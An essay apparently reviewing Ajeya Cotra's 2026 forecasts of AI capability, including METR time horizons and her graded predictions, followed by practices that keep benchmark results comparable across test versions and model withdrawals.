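On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast how long the leading time horizon on METR's software tasks would be by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later she wrote in a post that her forecast was much too low, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours if anyone could measure it.

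Opus 4.6's estimated 12-hour horizon prompted the revision, but she relied more on the underlying results. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months.

Her opinion of the measure changed too. Several people can share a month-long software project more easily than a one-hour bug fix, so a long project may be made up of many shorter tasks. If so, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any length, and the horizon would no longer be very useful as a measure. A colleague suggested measuring how long a team would need instead.

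Cotra kept one forecast from January, a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year. Other forecasters told her this seemed high, but in March she again thought it was about right, according to her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

Her March revision may have gone too far. According to Faisal's account of METR's November results, the best public models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is closer to the top of her January range than to 100 hours. But METR had replaced its task suite by then, so neither forecast can be scored on the tasks she had in mind.

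In August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she graded ten other predictions she had made in January. In each of five categories, she had made one prediction with about an 80% chance of coming true by December and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Among the likelier five, she judged that AI had matched a ten-year-old at Pokémon, solved the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and probably made a passable visual novel. A four-minute film with a plot seemed close, and she said it was unclear whether AI could plan a child's birthday party. None of the harder five had clearly come true. Four successes among the likelier five by December would match her 80% estimate.

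The prediction about a mathematics paper shows that a forecast's wording can differ from what the forecaster meant. The forecaster had given AI a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal. After AI solved more than a dozen open problems, she announced that this had happened. Readers objected that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. She then called the prediction ambiguous in its wording but "beaten in spirit", because she had been thinking mostly of the mathematics. This is a fair account of what she meant, but only she could give it, and a bettor on the other side could have rejected it.

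She also pointed out that her list was biased, because she had chosen tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. Any bet with criteria clear enough to settle without dispute probably has the same bias, so it will tend to make AI look more generally capable than it is.

### Practices that keep old ratings comparable

Readers can check Cotra's forecasts because the January version is still public, with its date and probabilities. Testers can make ratings checkable too, most simply by numbering the versions of a test. Epoch AI calls the corrected hardest tier of FrontierMath "v2", so readers can see why GPT-5.5 has two very different scores on it. By contrast, readers learned of the revised figures in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement from a comparison of archived copies.

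Readers can tell from a version number that two scores aren't comparable, but they can't use it to convert one score into the other. That requires running the same models on both versions, as METR did when it published old and new time horizons side by side. ARC Prize didn't re-run its six earlier models when it reworded the instructions for ARC-AGI-3, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from the new wording. Re-running just GPT-5.5 would probably have cost around $7,000, a sixth of the cost of re-running all six, and answered most of the question.

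Old results also have to stay available. ARC Prize keeps separate leaderboards for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so o3's clear lead over older programs on the first test is still on record. By contrast, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* had to reconstruct the Loebner contest's format from archived web pages, and couldn't establish how much the judges and the human contestants knew about each other, which matters because a judge can easily identify people they know.

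Testers are harder to accuse of reacting to new results if they publish their reasons for a change before those results come in. Chollet listed ARC-AGI-1's weaknesses years before o3 did well on it. But Anthropic dropped its lower AI research threshold two weeks after admitting doubts about whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it, and the timing made a defensible change look like an attempt to avoid the threshold. The change would have raised much less suspicion if Anthropic had proposed it a few months earlier for the same reasons.

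All of this is harder once a model is no longer available. Jones and Bergen could still include ELIZA in their Turing test almost sixty years after Weizenbaum wrote it. ARC Prize never got to run o3-preview on the full ARC-AGI-2, whereas METR ran its new tasks on o1-preview before OpenAI withdrew it. Companies could make such testing routine by giving testers notice before they withdraw a model, or by letting testers keep using it after the public loses access. Models that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.1, don't need these arrangements, because their makers can't take back the copies.
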